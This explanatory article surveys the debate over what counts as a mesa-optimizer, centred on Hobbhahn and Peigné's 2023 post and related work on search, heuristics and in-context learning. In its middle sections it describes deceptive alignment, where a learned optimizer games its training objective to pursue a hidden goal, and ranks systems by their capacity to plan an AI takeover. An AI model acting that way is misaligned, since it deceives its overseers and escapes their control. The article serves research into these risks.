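# "Clarifying mesa-optimization" (2023) and the competing definitions of inner optimizers

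## The original definition of a mesa-optimizer and the objections to it

A mesa-optimizer is a trained machine-learning model that is itself an optimizer. The term comes from AI safety researchers, who worry that a model trained on one objective may pursue another. Researchers disagree about what has to happen inside a model for it to count as a mesa-optimizer. In "Clarifying mesa-optimization", posted on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum on 21 March 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Pierre Peigné try to answer this question for neural networks. The post starts from a definition that five researchers proposed in 2019.

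### Training, transformers and search

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To train one, engineers choose a loss function, which measures how bad the network's outputs are on a set of examples. They then lower the loss by gradient descent, in which a computer repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, likens this to fitting a curve through data points. A classifier for 100 by 100 pixel photographs of cats and dogs maps 30,000 numbers to either 0 or 1. Training picks one such map from all those that different weights would give, and in that sense it is a search over weights. In reinforcement learning, the model is an agent acting in an environment, and training adjusts the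 weights so that its actions earn more reward.

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each word or piece of a word in its input into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer first uses attention to move information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value from every vector, compares each position's query with the keys, and adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query well. Models that generate text attend only to the current and earlier positions. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Attention and the feed-forward network each add their output to the vector they received instead of replacing it, and the running total, called the residual stream, carries information from the first layer to the last.

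One run from input to output is a forward pass. In a language model it yields a probability for every possible next word; the program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The number of layers is fixed, and *Searching for Search* (2022), a post from the research company Conjecture, draws out what this means for any algorithm inside a transformer. Information only travels upward through the layers, which puts a hard cap on how many steps can follow one another. Layers do not share weights either, so the network must learn a routine afresh at every depth where it needs it. (A model that writes out its reasoning gets around the cap to some extent, since each new word brings another forward pass.)

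These limits matter because textbook search algorithms take many steps. A game-playing program that looks ahead starts from the current position and repeatedly applies a model of the game to build a tree of possible futures. It scores the positions at the tips and carries the scores back to the moves available now. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which the Go program AlphaGo combined with neural networks, grows the tree unevenly, favouring the moves that have turned out best so far. A heuristic is a learned shortcut, such as "take the undefended piece", that usually gives a good answer without working through the alternatives. Neither is better in general. *Searching for Search* notes that a chess program that searches can be far shorter than a book of memorized openings but takes more computation to run.

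### The 2019 definition

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The elements can be outputs, policies, plans or strategies. Gradient descent qualifies, with the possible weights as its search space and the loss as its objective. If gradient descent produces a network that also qualifies, the training process is the base optimizer and the network is the mesa-optimizer. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", one level below instead of one above.)

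The word "internally" restricts the definition to systems that run a search themselves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm; its human designer searched among possible tools. Hubinger and colleagues treat ordinary image classifiers the same way, because training has optimized them for low error but they do not in general optimize anything themselves. Two systems can therefore behave identically even though only one is an optimizer. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the network itself, insofar as it implements a search, and not to a small agent inside it.

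For a concrete case the paper turns to TreeQN, an agent that Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *TreeQN and ATreeC*, built and tested on a box-pushing task and on Atari games. An ordinary deep Q-network (DQN) looks at the screen and directly estimates Q, the future reward to expect from each action. TreeQN puts a tree in between. It encodes the current state as a vector z. For every action a, one learned function predicts the vector z′ of the state that would follow, and another predicts the immediate reward r. The same functions then apply to each predicted state, down to a fixed depth, so that four actions and a depth of two give sixteen branches. A learned value function V scores the states at the tips. In the simplest version the scores travel back up the tree by the rule

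Q(z, a) = r(z, a) + γ · max Q(z′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′ and γ is a discount on later rewards. At the tips, γ · V(z′) replaces the last term. Farquhar and colleagues actually used a weighted average in place of the maximum, so that the training signal would reach every branch and not only the best one.

TreeQN meets every part of the definition. Its tree generates candidate sequences of actions, and it evaluates them by an explicit criterion, predicted reward plus predicted value. TreeQN's designers built in this search, but Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a DQN agent with a sufficiently expressive network could learn a similar algorithm on its own.

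TreeQN is a less clear example than it looks, though, because its basic training rewards only an accurate final Q and doesn't force the predicted states to resemble real future states. Farquhar and colleagues say that one can equally view TreeQN as a network with tree-shaped layers and no model of the environment. Training the predicted rewards to match observed rewards improved performance, but their method for matching the predicted states to real ones did not. They left reliably interpretable plans as an open problem. So even when engineers build the tree into the network, it isn't obvious that its branches represent plans. A tree that gradient descent found on its own would presumably be harder to recognize.

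### Base objective and mesa-objective

The base objective is the criterion training uses to select among possible networks. The mesa-objective is the criterion a mesa-optimizer uses to select among its own candidates. Programmers specify only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever criterion produced good results in training. Once training ends, the base objective no longer affects what the network does.

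Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the gap between mesa-objective and base objective with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Reaching something red earns the same score in these mazes, so training does not select between the two objectives. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may go to the door or, just as reliably, to the red objects. They call the second outcome pseudo-alignment, and the problem of closing the gap the inner alignment problem. (Outer alignment concerns the gap between the base objective and what the programmers wanted.) They also use evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness and produced people who may decide not to have children, but only as an evocative analogy.

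The mismatch worried them because competence can carry over to a new situation when the objective does not. In the new maze, a pseudo-aligned agent gets efficiently to the wrong place instead of wandering about as an incompetent agent would. A powerful search could also turn up extreme actions that no programmer intended. They were most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer models the base objective well enough to score highly on it during training, as a means to its own different objective. These terms are still in use. Hanada's notes, a course text for undergraduates, explain inner alignment in much the same way and add that the problem is not specific to reinforcement learning, since a model that learns to predict the next word could also become a mesa-optimizer.

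### The case for a definition by internal structure

The paper defines an optimizer by its internal workings rather than by the simpler test of whether its behaviour looks like the pursuit of a goal. Evan Hubinger explained why in a February 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast. Suppose an agent trains on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, and then meets larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. An agent that learned to reach the exit and one that learned to reach the arrow behave identically throughout training. An agent that searches and one that relies on a collection of heuristics might also behave identically. Since the training data do not separate them, which one gradient descent produces must depend on its inductive biases, its tendency to favour some internal arrangements over others. Hubinger argued that estimating how likely an optimizer is therefore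 requires knowing what an optimizer looks like inside.

Daniel Filan, the host, objected that gradient descent mostly selects on behaviour and that very little was known about the internals of networks. Hubinger agreed with both, but held that behaviour on the training data does not settle the important question.

Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author of the 2019 paper, made a related point in online comments. He argued that any description of a system as an agent with an objective will fail somewhere, and that one cannot predict where if the system is described only as looking as if it optimizes for X. But if the system makes its decisions using an internal evaluation of X, one can at least expect failures where that evaluation is not properly connected to the rest of the system.

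These arguments make a good case that internal structure matters for behaviour in new situations, but they do not show that search is the structure that matters. The exit-seeking agent and the arrow-seeking agent would behave differently in the larger maze whether both were searching with different criteria or both were following heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote. Their underlying concern is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives enough structure to expect one, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or even sufficient.

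### Objections and replies

Matthew Barnett (2019), in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, argued that the definition excludes humans, who are supposed to be the typical mesa-optimizers, with evolution as the base optimizer. He suspected that a person making a decision usually considers three or four alternatives at most and so relies mostly on heuristics, and there is little reason to think that the brain evaluates even those few against an explicit objective function.

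Barnett's second case is a simple feed-forward network in a maze game where going to the nearest key is a good proxy for reward. The network could use a single rule, which is to follow the wall until a key comes into view and then move towards it. It would look like a key-maximizer to an observer, and it would presumably keep collecting keys where they were no longer useful. This would be an inner alignment failure with hardly any search involved. Barnett therefore preferred the term "malign generalization", which describes a system trained for one thing doing something else in deployment that is worse than failing completely. The choice of term matters in practice because researchers who expect an explicit objective may build tools to extract it from the network, and those tools will work poorly if there isn't one.

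Some of the replies defended the definition. One commenter suggested that the 9/11 attackers had searched over plans in the sense the paper describes. Barnett allowed that some deliberation in terrorist organizations might count, but he had in mind more typical human activity, like walking around or working at a job. Another commenter imagined an architect designing a prison for three inmates. Alice spends every free moment trying to escape. Carol never plans an escape, though she would walk through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on escaping for one. Bob's personality is more like Carol's, but the architect has to treat him like Alice. Five layers of security, each 90% reliable, will hold Carol with 99.999% certainty, but Bob will engineer a situation in which all five fail at once. On this view, it is enough that explicit search in pursuit of a misaligned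 goal accounts for an appreciable part of what a system does. That seems right as a point about risk. It also makes mesa-optimization a matter of degree, which is the direction Hobbhahn and Peigné later took.

Mikulik conceded more in his reply, writing that the paper had conflated two claims. He was happy to drop the first, that optimization is a good description of agents. The second, which he labelled "Mesa≠Base", is that however agents are best described, a system's own goals will in general differ from the reward that shaped it. Humans are not a counterexample to this second claim. Rohin Shah, another participant in the discussion, likewise wanted people to worry about systems that it makes sense to call goal-directed and whose goal differs from the base objective, whether or not they contain an explicit search. Mikulik agreed and admitted that this was what he usually meant by "mesa-optimiser".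 The drawback of relying on "Mesa≠Base" alone is that it doesn't specify what to look for inside a network.

Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, had raised a different difficulty within weeks of the paper. A search process, which Demski calls "selection", can try many candidates, get feedback on each and keep the best, while a control process gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, reads its sensors and adjusts its course, but it flies only one path. A thermostat corrects the temperature without comparing alternatives, and a more complicated version might have no single part that represents the target. Demski likens plants to very complex thermostats. The 2019 definition excludes all of these, which Demski thought "isn't obviously right", because systems seem to become agent-like before they start to search. A controller without search might be severely misaligned,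 though it would not explicitly plan a betrayal.

A system can also combine search and control. A chess program is a controller because it gets only one try at each real game, but it chooses its moves by searching. Demski calls search inside a controller the best known way to build a powerful one. Conversely, as evaluating each candidate takes more resources, search turns into pure control because the system can no longer compare candidates. A transformer has a fixed amount of computation in each forward pass, so one might expect what it learns to fall somewhere between the two.

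In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defined optimization by its effect on the world rather than by internal structure. Under this definition, an optimizing system is a physical system that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². Starting from a guess of 1.0, it repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the slope, 4x(x² − 2). If someone overwrites the current guess while the program is running, it will still converge on 1.414. A tree also qualifies, since it keeps growing after losing a branch. The bottle cap does not, because nothing tends to bring back a water molecule that gets out.

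Flint's definition works well for trees and for teams of builders, but it is less help with the computation inside a network. *Searching for Search* points this out using an image classifier, with the network's internal state as the configuration and its possible classifications as the targets. Layer by layer, the network reduces a vast range of images, full of noise and irrelevant detail, to probability distributions that are each concentrated on a single class. Changing a few pixels usually leaves the classification the same. Under Flint's definition this looks like optimization, yet Hubinger and colleagues chose an image classifier as their example of a network that does not optimize. Flint himself listed a feed-forward face recognizer as an AI system but not an optimizing system. Convergence on a small target is therefore too weak a test for optimization inside a network, because nearly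 any network that does its job would pass.

The classifier seems to lack a set of candidates and a separate step that evaluates them. But a definition that requires both in their textbook form may exclude too much. *Searching for Search* observes that people often solve problems without listing possible solutions. A chess player may look for threats first, and so rule out most moves without considering them one by one.

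## What "Clarifying mesa-optimization" argues

In *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023) also reason from how people play chess. They wrote the post in the winter 2022 cohort of SERI MATS, a training programme for new AI alignment researchers, with feedback from Evan Hubinger and two others. They had originally imagined that a mesa-optimizer would run a procedure like MCTS or gradient descent somewhere inside it. By the time of the post they thought this unlikely, at least for transformers and for convolutional networks, a common design for processing images. *Searching for Search* had already argued that a network's search would be hard to recognize because the network would compress the candidates into higher-level patterns. Hobbhahn and Peigné add that the network will probably also explore those candidates in a messy way.

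The post received a modest response. LessWrong's topic page *Mesa-Optimization* lists it with six comments and 38 points, a score based on readers' votes. The same page lists *Searching for Search* with 98 points and the introduction to the 2019 paper with 188.

### The grandmaster with one second to move

The main analogy in *Clarifying mesa-optimization* is a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move, which is too little time for a sophisticated tree search, so the grandmaster relies on heuristics. Years of play have shaped these heuristics, and many come from explicit searches the grandmaster did with more time. Even with more time, a strong player takes shortcuts in the search. The player ignores some branches from the start and, in a familiar position, may already know the best play for the next five rounds. Better players skip more of the tree. Hobbhahn and Peigné expect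 networks to work in roughly this way, using "a complicated stack of heuristics" that borrows elements from several search procedures.

They contrast this with a "clean" algorithm, by which they mean one that someone could easily write as a short program or that repeats one simple step. MCTS is their standard example. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the version in AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program that learned only by playing against itself. Each round of the search, called a simulation, starts from the current position s and follows the move a with the highest value of Q(s, a) + U(s, a). Q is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus for moves that look promising but that the search has rarely tried:

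U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here P is the probability the neural network gives the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, the sum runs over all moves b from that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path. In training games, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move and then favoured the moves it had tried most often. Hobbhahn and Peigné doubt that gradient descent would build a loop like this into a network's weights.

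### Two questions about definition

Before making that case, "Clarifying mesa-optimization" considers how to define mesa-optimization accurately. It quotes a passage in which Hubinger and colleagues describe a network that searches through possible plans "according to some objective function", and says it is very hard to decide which networks this covers. It suggests that sparse linear regression could be argued to qualify, as could an attention layer, because it scans many inputs and reweighs them. The paper calls this an unhelpful way to think about transformers, though it might technically meet the criterion.

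"Clarifying mesa-optimization" quotes a passage that is looser than the 2019 paper's full definition, which also requires the system to represent its objective explicitly. The full definition only partly resolves the problems raised by the examples in "Clarifying mesa-optimization". Sparse linear regression, for instance, predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, with most of the weights set to zero. A program fits the weights by minimizing an explicit quantity, the prediction error plus a penalty for using many inputs. That program is an optimizer in the 2019 sense, but it corresponds to the base optimizer. The fitted formula is not a mesa-optimizer because it only multiplies and adds.

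Attention is harder to rule out, because matching keys against a query resembles judging candidates by a criterion. The resulting weights even provably maximize the average match score plus a term that rewards spreading the weight around. But the layer computes the weights from a formula without comparing alternative sets of weights. It also scores pieces of the input to read from, whereas the candidates in the 2019 paper are outputs, policies, plans or strategies. Most readers of the full definition would probably exclude a single attention layer. It is much less clear what "explicitly represented" means for several layers working together, so Hobbhahn and Peigné are right that there is a difficulty, though their examples overstate it.

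They do not try to repair the definition. Whether transformers "truly" do mesa-optimization is, in their view, not a meaningful question, and they ask instead which kind of mesa-optimization could lead to catastrophe. Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances), deception and goals that differ from ours would all help an AI system to take over. They think that the ability to plan over a long period raises the risk most, and they place systems on a spectrum according to how well they can do it:

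- At the lower end are powerful language models that can take in very long texts and that reason step by step in writing. Planning a takeover this way seems hard to Hobbhahn and Peigné, but not impossible.
- In the middle are language models that also have a powerful memory. Such a model could write plans on a scratchpad or in a database and use them later.
- At the upper end is an AI that simulates large parts of the world, searches over the simulations and carries out the plan that scores highest. It might simulate how a large number of people would react to a political event, or how a medicine would affect the body.

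AI agents in late 2026 reason in text before acting, keep notes in files and work on long software tasks, so they belong around the middle of the scale. An AI at the upper end would also have to predict whole societies well enough to choose between plans.

This spectrum measures how dangerous a system's planning could be if its objective were bad. It does not measure how far the mesa-objective differs from the base objective, which was the other part of the original concern. A system with a harmless objective would rank as high as one with a harmful objective if their planning were the same.

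### Five reasons to expect heuristics

Hobbhahn and Peigné first argue that most tasks do not require open-ended optimization, and that complicated heuristics can probably approximate well enough the limited optimization some tasks do require. Gradient descent would then not need to rediscover MCTS or any other human-designed search algorithm.

Even where search would help, the number of layers limits how many steps a forward pass can run. A network with n layers would probably do better using them for heuristics than for n steps of MCTS. The main part of AlphaGo Zero's larger network has 79 layers, so one simulation per layer would give about a twentieth of the 1,600 simulations that AlphaGo Zero ran for each move in training. Even that is optimistic, because each simulation also needs a run of the whole network to evaluate the new position.

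This argument is stronger against MCTS than against search in general. In MCTS, the results of earlier simulations determine which branches later ones explore, so most of the work has to happen in sequence. A search to a small fixed depth can process its branches in parallel, as TreeQN does. A transformer with dozens of layers might be able to do something similar.

Hobbhahn and Peigné's argument from space relies on superposition, a network's ability to store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. They think an efficient network would use superposition to perform several steps at once or to store highly compressed heuristics, even if these fail in some unusual cases. A clean algorithm would waste space, since the network would need a similar copy of it in layer after layer.

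One commenter called this inconsistent, arguing that if superposition lets a network do so much at once, the network has room for the redundant copies, especially when they serve a general search process that lowers the loss on many tasks. One author replied that the network would still be running copies of the same layer and that using the space for something else seemed more efficient, but was "very uncertain about this argument". *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, a later LessWrong post, supports the commenter's premise with theoretical constructions in which a single feed-forward layer computes many true-or-false functions of features that are themselves in superposition.

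Even with superposition, though, copies of a search step take up some of a network's finite weights, and those weights cannot also store an unrelated heuristic. Whether gradient descent would use weights this way depends on how much each extra step of search lowers the loss. Neither side had evidence about that, and the commenter's point about usefulness across many tasks seems at least as plausible as the reply. The space argument therefore only weakly supports expecting heuristics.

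The residual stream is a reason to expect some search. Because it carries a consistent state through the layers, a network could simulate several actions and evaluate them in a later layer. Attention would narrow a large set of options to a small one, and the feed-forward layers would process the remaining options. Hobbhahn and Peigné conclude that transformers and AlphaZero's networks, which also have a residual stream, can already have aspects of depth-limited search. Their conclusion relies on treating attention as having "important aspects of search", which is close to the description they had earlier called unhelpful. If a network did generate candidate actions and compare them by predicted outcome, it would come close to meeting the 2019 definition, however few layers it used.

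### How well AlphaGo Zero plays without search

The paper's last reason is empirical. AlphaGo Zero still plays very well without MCTS, when it takes the move its network rates most probable. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* gives its Elo rating in that mode as 3,055 and adds that this is "higher than the best human players". In the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to win about 75% of their games.

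The rating is correct, but the comparison with humans is not. Silver and colleagues report the following results from a tournament among programs:

| Player | Elo rating | Result against humans |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | – |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 |
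| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 | – |

The network alone rates below AlphaGo Fan, which played a European champion rather than one of the world's best players. Top human ratings are considerably higher. In *The Reign of Ke Jie*, a 2016 Go forum discussion, a participant gives 3,559 as the peak goratings.org rating of Lee Changho, a leading player of an earlier generation. The blog post *Truth From Zero?* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero's 5,185 more than 1,500 points above the best humans, which implies a top human rating below 3,685. Ratings from different sources may not match exactly, but Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie their scale to human play. A player rated 500 points higher than an opponent wins about 95% of games.

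A weaker claim is still interesting. A single forward pass seems to be enough for professional strength, since Fan Hui's rating was 2,908 when he played AlphaGo. Hobbhahn and Peigné say this is not evidence of mesa-optimization, because the network might be simulating moves or using heuristics that approximate the results of simulation.

The way AlphaGo Zero learned makes it an unusually good match for the hurried grandmaster. Its training minimizes the loss

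l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²,

where z is the result of the game and v the network's prediction of it. The middle term pushes the network's move probabilities p towards π, the probabilities that came out of the full tree search. (The last term keeps the weights θ small.) The network therefore learns to give at once the answers that MCTS took 1,600 simulations to find. Most networks do not have a search algorithm as their teacher, so AlphaGo Zero may show heuristics at their best.

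Even so, adding the search back raises the rating by 2,130 points. In Go, at least, very good heuristics are a poor substitute for search, which counts against the argument from need. A network could perform much better if it could fit a useful amount of search into its forward pass.

### Is the hurried grandmaster an optimizer?

Hobbhahn and Peigné write that the grandmaster's one-second decision process "is not an optimizer itself" and that the grandmaster is not optimizing at that moment. But they also write that current transformers "already do mesa-optimization", only not well enough for meaningful long-term planning. If transformers resemble the grandmaster, these statements can't both be true unless "optimization" means something different in each.

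The post probably uses "mesa-optimization" in two senses. In the 2019 sense, neither the grandmaster nor the transformer is running an optimizer. In the post's own sense, a network does more mesa-optimization the more its heuristics contain or approximate parts of a search. This removes the contradiction, but "approximate" is a weak condition. A book of memorized chess openings approximates the results of a search without doing any. Requiring that optimization shaped the heuristics doesn't help, because gradient descent shapes every trained network, including the image classifiers that Hubinger and colleagues wanted to exclude. Flint's definition had the same problem. The claim that a network contains parts of a search is more substantial because it could be false, but the post gives no way to measure how much of a search a network contains.

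One commenter was only somewhat interested in how much mesa-optimization is happening, and would rather know what cognitive work a model is doing, how, and towards what ends. One of the authors agreed. This may well be the better question, because a single measure of "mesa-optimization" would have to combine things as different as looking two moves ahead and recalling a memorized reply.

### Planning outside the forward pass

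The arguments for heuristics are about a single forward pass. But the spectrum of dangerous systems begins with models that reason by generating text and continues with models that plan on a scratchpad. The extra forward passes let these models repeat steps, which a single pass doesn't allow. In principle, such a model could carry out a clean algorithm in writing by listing the available moves, scoring them, returning to the most promising one and continuing until it ran out of room.

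Hobbhahn and Peigné say that their arguments would all need rethinking if architectures changed fundamentally, for example by becoming more recurrent, with a network's results feeding back into it. Generating text is already a narrow kind of recurrence. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* guessed that general-purpose search would be very awkward if each step had to be squeezed into a single word. The participant estimated that a word contributes roughly ten bits, enough to pick one option out of a thousand, and considered the reply that the bits accumulate over many words, but doubted that the bits simply add up.

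Even if Hobbhahn and Peigné are right that forward passes contain only heuristics, the systems they worry about most could still run a recognizable search. This also matters for detection, because people can read a plan on a scratchpad, unlike heuristics spread across a network's weights, though the plan may not reflect everything the model is computing.

### Gradual growth without a warning sign

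Hobbhahn and Peigné expect mesa-optimization to develop gradually if it consists of many heuristics. OpenAI's GPT-2 would do a bit of it, GPT-3 a bit more and GPT-4 more still, with no sudden switch from none to full mesa-optimization. They found this encouraging because researchers would have time to study mesa-optimization before it became too powerful. Researchers might even derive scaling laws for it, which are formulas that would predict how it changes as models grow.

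"Clarifying mesa-optimization" adds that behaviour could still jump, a qualification that deserves more weight than the paper gives it. Suppose a plan has ten steps and fails if any step fails. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing the plan rises from about 11% to 60%. A gradual change inside the network could therefore look quite sudden to the people affected by it.

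"Clarifying mesa-optimization" argues that there will be no clear sign that a model is optimizing. Search may look different from one setting to another, so looking for patterns that hold across networks and architectures might be misguided. The paper reports growing pessimism about finding general tools that could tell whether a model is currently doing mesa-optimization. That is hard to reconcile with its hope for scaling laws, since a scaling law requires a measurable quantity.

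"Clarifying mesa-optimization" also predicts that little of what researchers learn about search in toy models will carry over to large ones. It suggests that studying how toy networks play chess to understand how future models would plan a takeover might be about as fruitful as studying how babies plan their hand movements to understand how adults would. A commenter accepted this as an argument against transferring results directly, but thought that researchers who don't yet know how to study planning should still start with simple cases. One author agreed that toy models were better than nothing. This author had already trained some small networks but had not found time to interpret them, and was mainly looking for evidence against the post's hypothesis, such as a small model that did fairly general optimization.

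## General-purpose search and in-context learning as inner optimization

Hobbhahn and Peigné expect a network to use different heuristics for different tasks rather than a general-purpose search process. Seven months earlier, John Wentworth had argued in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) that trained systems probably will contain such a process. Hobbhahn and Peigné's view is also challenged by research on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Some of this research suggests that transformers already run gradient descent, a very clean example of an optimizer, while processing the prompt.

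### A search process that accepts many goals

Wentworth noticed that people who talked about "search" often pictured a program that generates complete plans and discards the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store does very little of this. Free time is scarce and shops are plentiful, so the person first finds a gap in the calendar and then picks a shop near where they will be. Frozen food has to go straight home, which rules out most of the day. A few constraints like these eliminate nearly all possible plans before the person considers any in full.

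Wentworth therefore defines general-purpose search by its input and output. The search process takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The definition does not specify how the process finds the plan. Such a process is retargetable, meaning it can be given a new goal without being rebuilt. The route-finding algorithm A*, for example, accepts any start and any destination. Retargetability is useful even for a single task, because the process can call itself on subproblems. To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento.

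Efficient search needs heuristics, and Wentworth argues that there are general methods for producing them, even though heuristics seem too specialized for a general tool. A shortcut for finding routes, for example, doesn't help moderate an online debate. The best-understood general method is problem relaxation, which means ignoring most of the constraints, solving the easier problem and using its solution as a guide to the full one. If you ignore a maze's walls, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line, so straight-line distance is a reasonable guide to which corridor to try first. Heuristics also tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For a busy person, checking the calendar first is as useful for planning holidays as it is for planning workouts.

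Wentworth argues that training would find such a process because it is compact, an argument he takes from the 2019 paper. When a policy needs fewer parameters, more parameters are free to take any value, so more settings of the weights implement that policy and training is more likely to land on one of them. If the training problems are varied enough, training should favor a few general parts over many specialized ones. Wentworth adds that a system might improve very quickly once it acquired general-purpose search, and that researchers who located the search process might be able to give it a goal of their choice.

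Wentworth's search is closer to the hurried grandmaster than it may sound, since it uses many heuristics and needn't resemble MCTS. A commenter on *Clarifying mesa-optimization* agreed that search without heuristics would be very inefficient, but still expected a network to have generally useful problem-solving circuits. Many "value shards" (learned drives that become active in particular situations) would call these circuits as subroutines. One of the post's authors was "very uncertain" about such circuits and asked for falsifiable predictions about them. The disagreement seems to be about how much circuitry different tasks share. Hobbhahn and Peigné expect a language model to use different circuits for Go and for chess, but if Wentworth is right, those circuits probably overlap a good deal.

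### Why learned search would be hard to recognize

*Searching for Search* considers what Wentworth's idea would mean for someone looking inside a network. A process that settles on one of 2^N candidate solutions has done N bits of optimization, and many of those bits may come from compression. Strong chess players remember a board as a few familiar groups of pieces, but they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random, so their concepts must leave out most possible arrangements. A network that searched over concepts like these might compare threats or types of position, in which case a researcher who looked for a list of candidate moves would not find one.

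The goal could be just as hard to find. In MCTS it is an evaluation function, and in A* it is a location on the map. A learned search that broke its problem into subproblems would have a succession of temporary goals, in a form nobody can specify in advance. *Searching for Search* still considers retargetability a good place to start. If the same search machinery is used for many goals, the goal must come from elsewhere in the network, and researchers could look for that separation between goal and search.

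By 2024, one researcher doubted that looking for search was worthwhile because the concept was so broad. Gradient descent repeatedly modifies a single candidate, whereas binary search starts with every candidate and discards half of them at each step. A definition broad enough to include both is little help in deciding what to look for in a network. If a network only approximates search with a series of heuristics, finding them may not reveal a consistent goal. The researcher suggested looking instead for individual steps, such as evaluating or eliminating an option. This is a more modest project, but it suits the kind of network Hobbhahn and Peigné describe.

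### The cost of searching

Ivan Vendrov (2022) argues more directly against the compactness argument in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*. Short programs can be extremely slow. The shortest way to sort a list is probably to shuffle it until it happens to be in order, which would take practically forever for a long list. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent, however, works under a fixed budget of computation and memory, which Vendrov illustrates as 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. A network that uses part of this budget to evaluate candidates has less left for a better policy.

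Vendrov allows for exceptions. Search might win in randomly generated mazes, which have few regularities to exploit. Evolution also had to fit everything into a small genome, which favours short descriptions, whereas current networks have far more parameters than they need. The argument does not rule out goal-directed behaviour without search, of the kind Demski calls control.

Some of the dispute is about what "search" means. Vendrov counts a process as search only if it evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one. By that definition, a person who considers a few dozen possibilities and relies on abstraction for the rest is "not very search-like", yet Wentworth has exactly this kind of process in mind. Vendrov objected that Wentworth's definition seems to include Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves a set of linear equations directly without trying any answers. The reply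 in the comments was that search, in Wentworth's sense, excludes methods that only work on a few kinds of problem.

They also disagree about an empirical question, whether gradient descent favours short descriptions strongly enough to matter, and neither had direct evidence from trained networks. The transformer architecture weakens one of Wentworth's arguments, though. A search process that calls itself saves space only if it can reuse the same weights, which a transformer can do from one generated word to the next but not within a forward pass. General-purpose search therefore seems more likely to appear over a long stretch of generated text than inside a single pass.

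### One step of gradient descent as attention

In-context learning gives a much more specific candidate for an inner optimizer. Another commenter on "Clarifying mesa-optimization" listed three papers suggesting that "models are doing literal gradient descent". One of the post's authors replied that the evidence was "not very conclusive" and that they had treated the idea as an initial hypothesis. Of the three, *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) has the simplest construction.

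Suppose that a prompt contains N examples, each with an input xᵢ and an answer yᵢ, followed by a new input x_q. One way to answer is to fit a linear model, y = Wx, by gradient descent on the squared error

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)².

The slope of this loss is (1/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. At W = 0 it reduces to −(1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ, so one step of size η in the opposite direction gives W = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ. The model's prediction for the new input is then

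ŷ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x_q).

A linear attention layer can do exactly this calculation, with x_q as the query, the xᵢ as keys and the yᵢ as values. Linear attention is standard attention without the softmax, which turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one.

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query of 3 and a step size of 0.4, the first example contributes 2 × (1 × 3) = 6 and the second contributes 4 × (2 × 3) = 24. Multiplying the total of 30 by 0.4/2 gives 6, which is correct because both examples lie on the line y = 2x. A softmax average of the values 2 and 4 could not produce this answer because it cannot exceed 4.

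The step size happens to be ideal here. With a step size of 0.2, the first layer predicts only 3. It also subtracts from each answer the part that the model already accounts for, which leaves errors of 1 and 2. A second layer takes a step on these errors and adds 1.5 to the prediction, making 4.5. Every further layer halves the remaining distance to 6. The network never needs to store W, because each layer changes the data instead.

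### What trained transformers learned

This construction shows what a transformer could do. To find out what training produces, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, each with ten examples and ten numbers per input. The trained layer performed exactly as well as one gradient step with the best step size, and after rescaling, its weights matched the construction. Like the gradient step, it made errors that rose steeply on inputs larger than those in training. In the worked example, a step of 0.4 becomes too large if every number doubles, and it predicts 48 when the right answer is 12.

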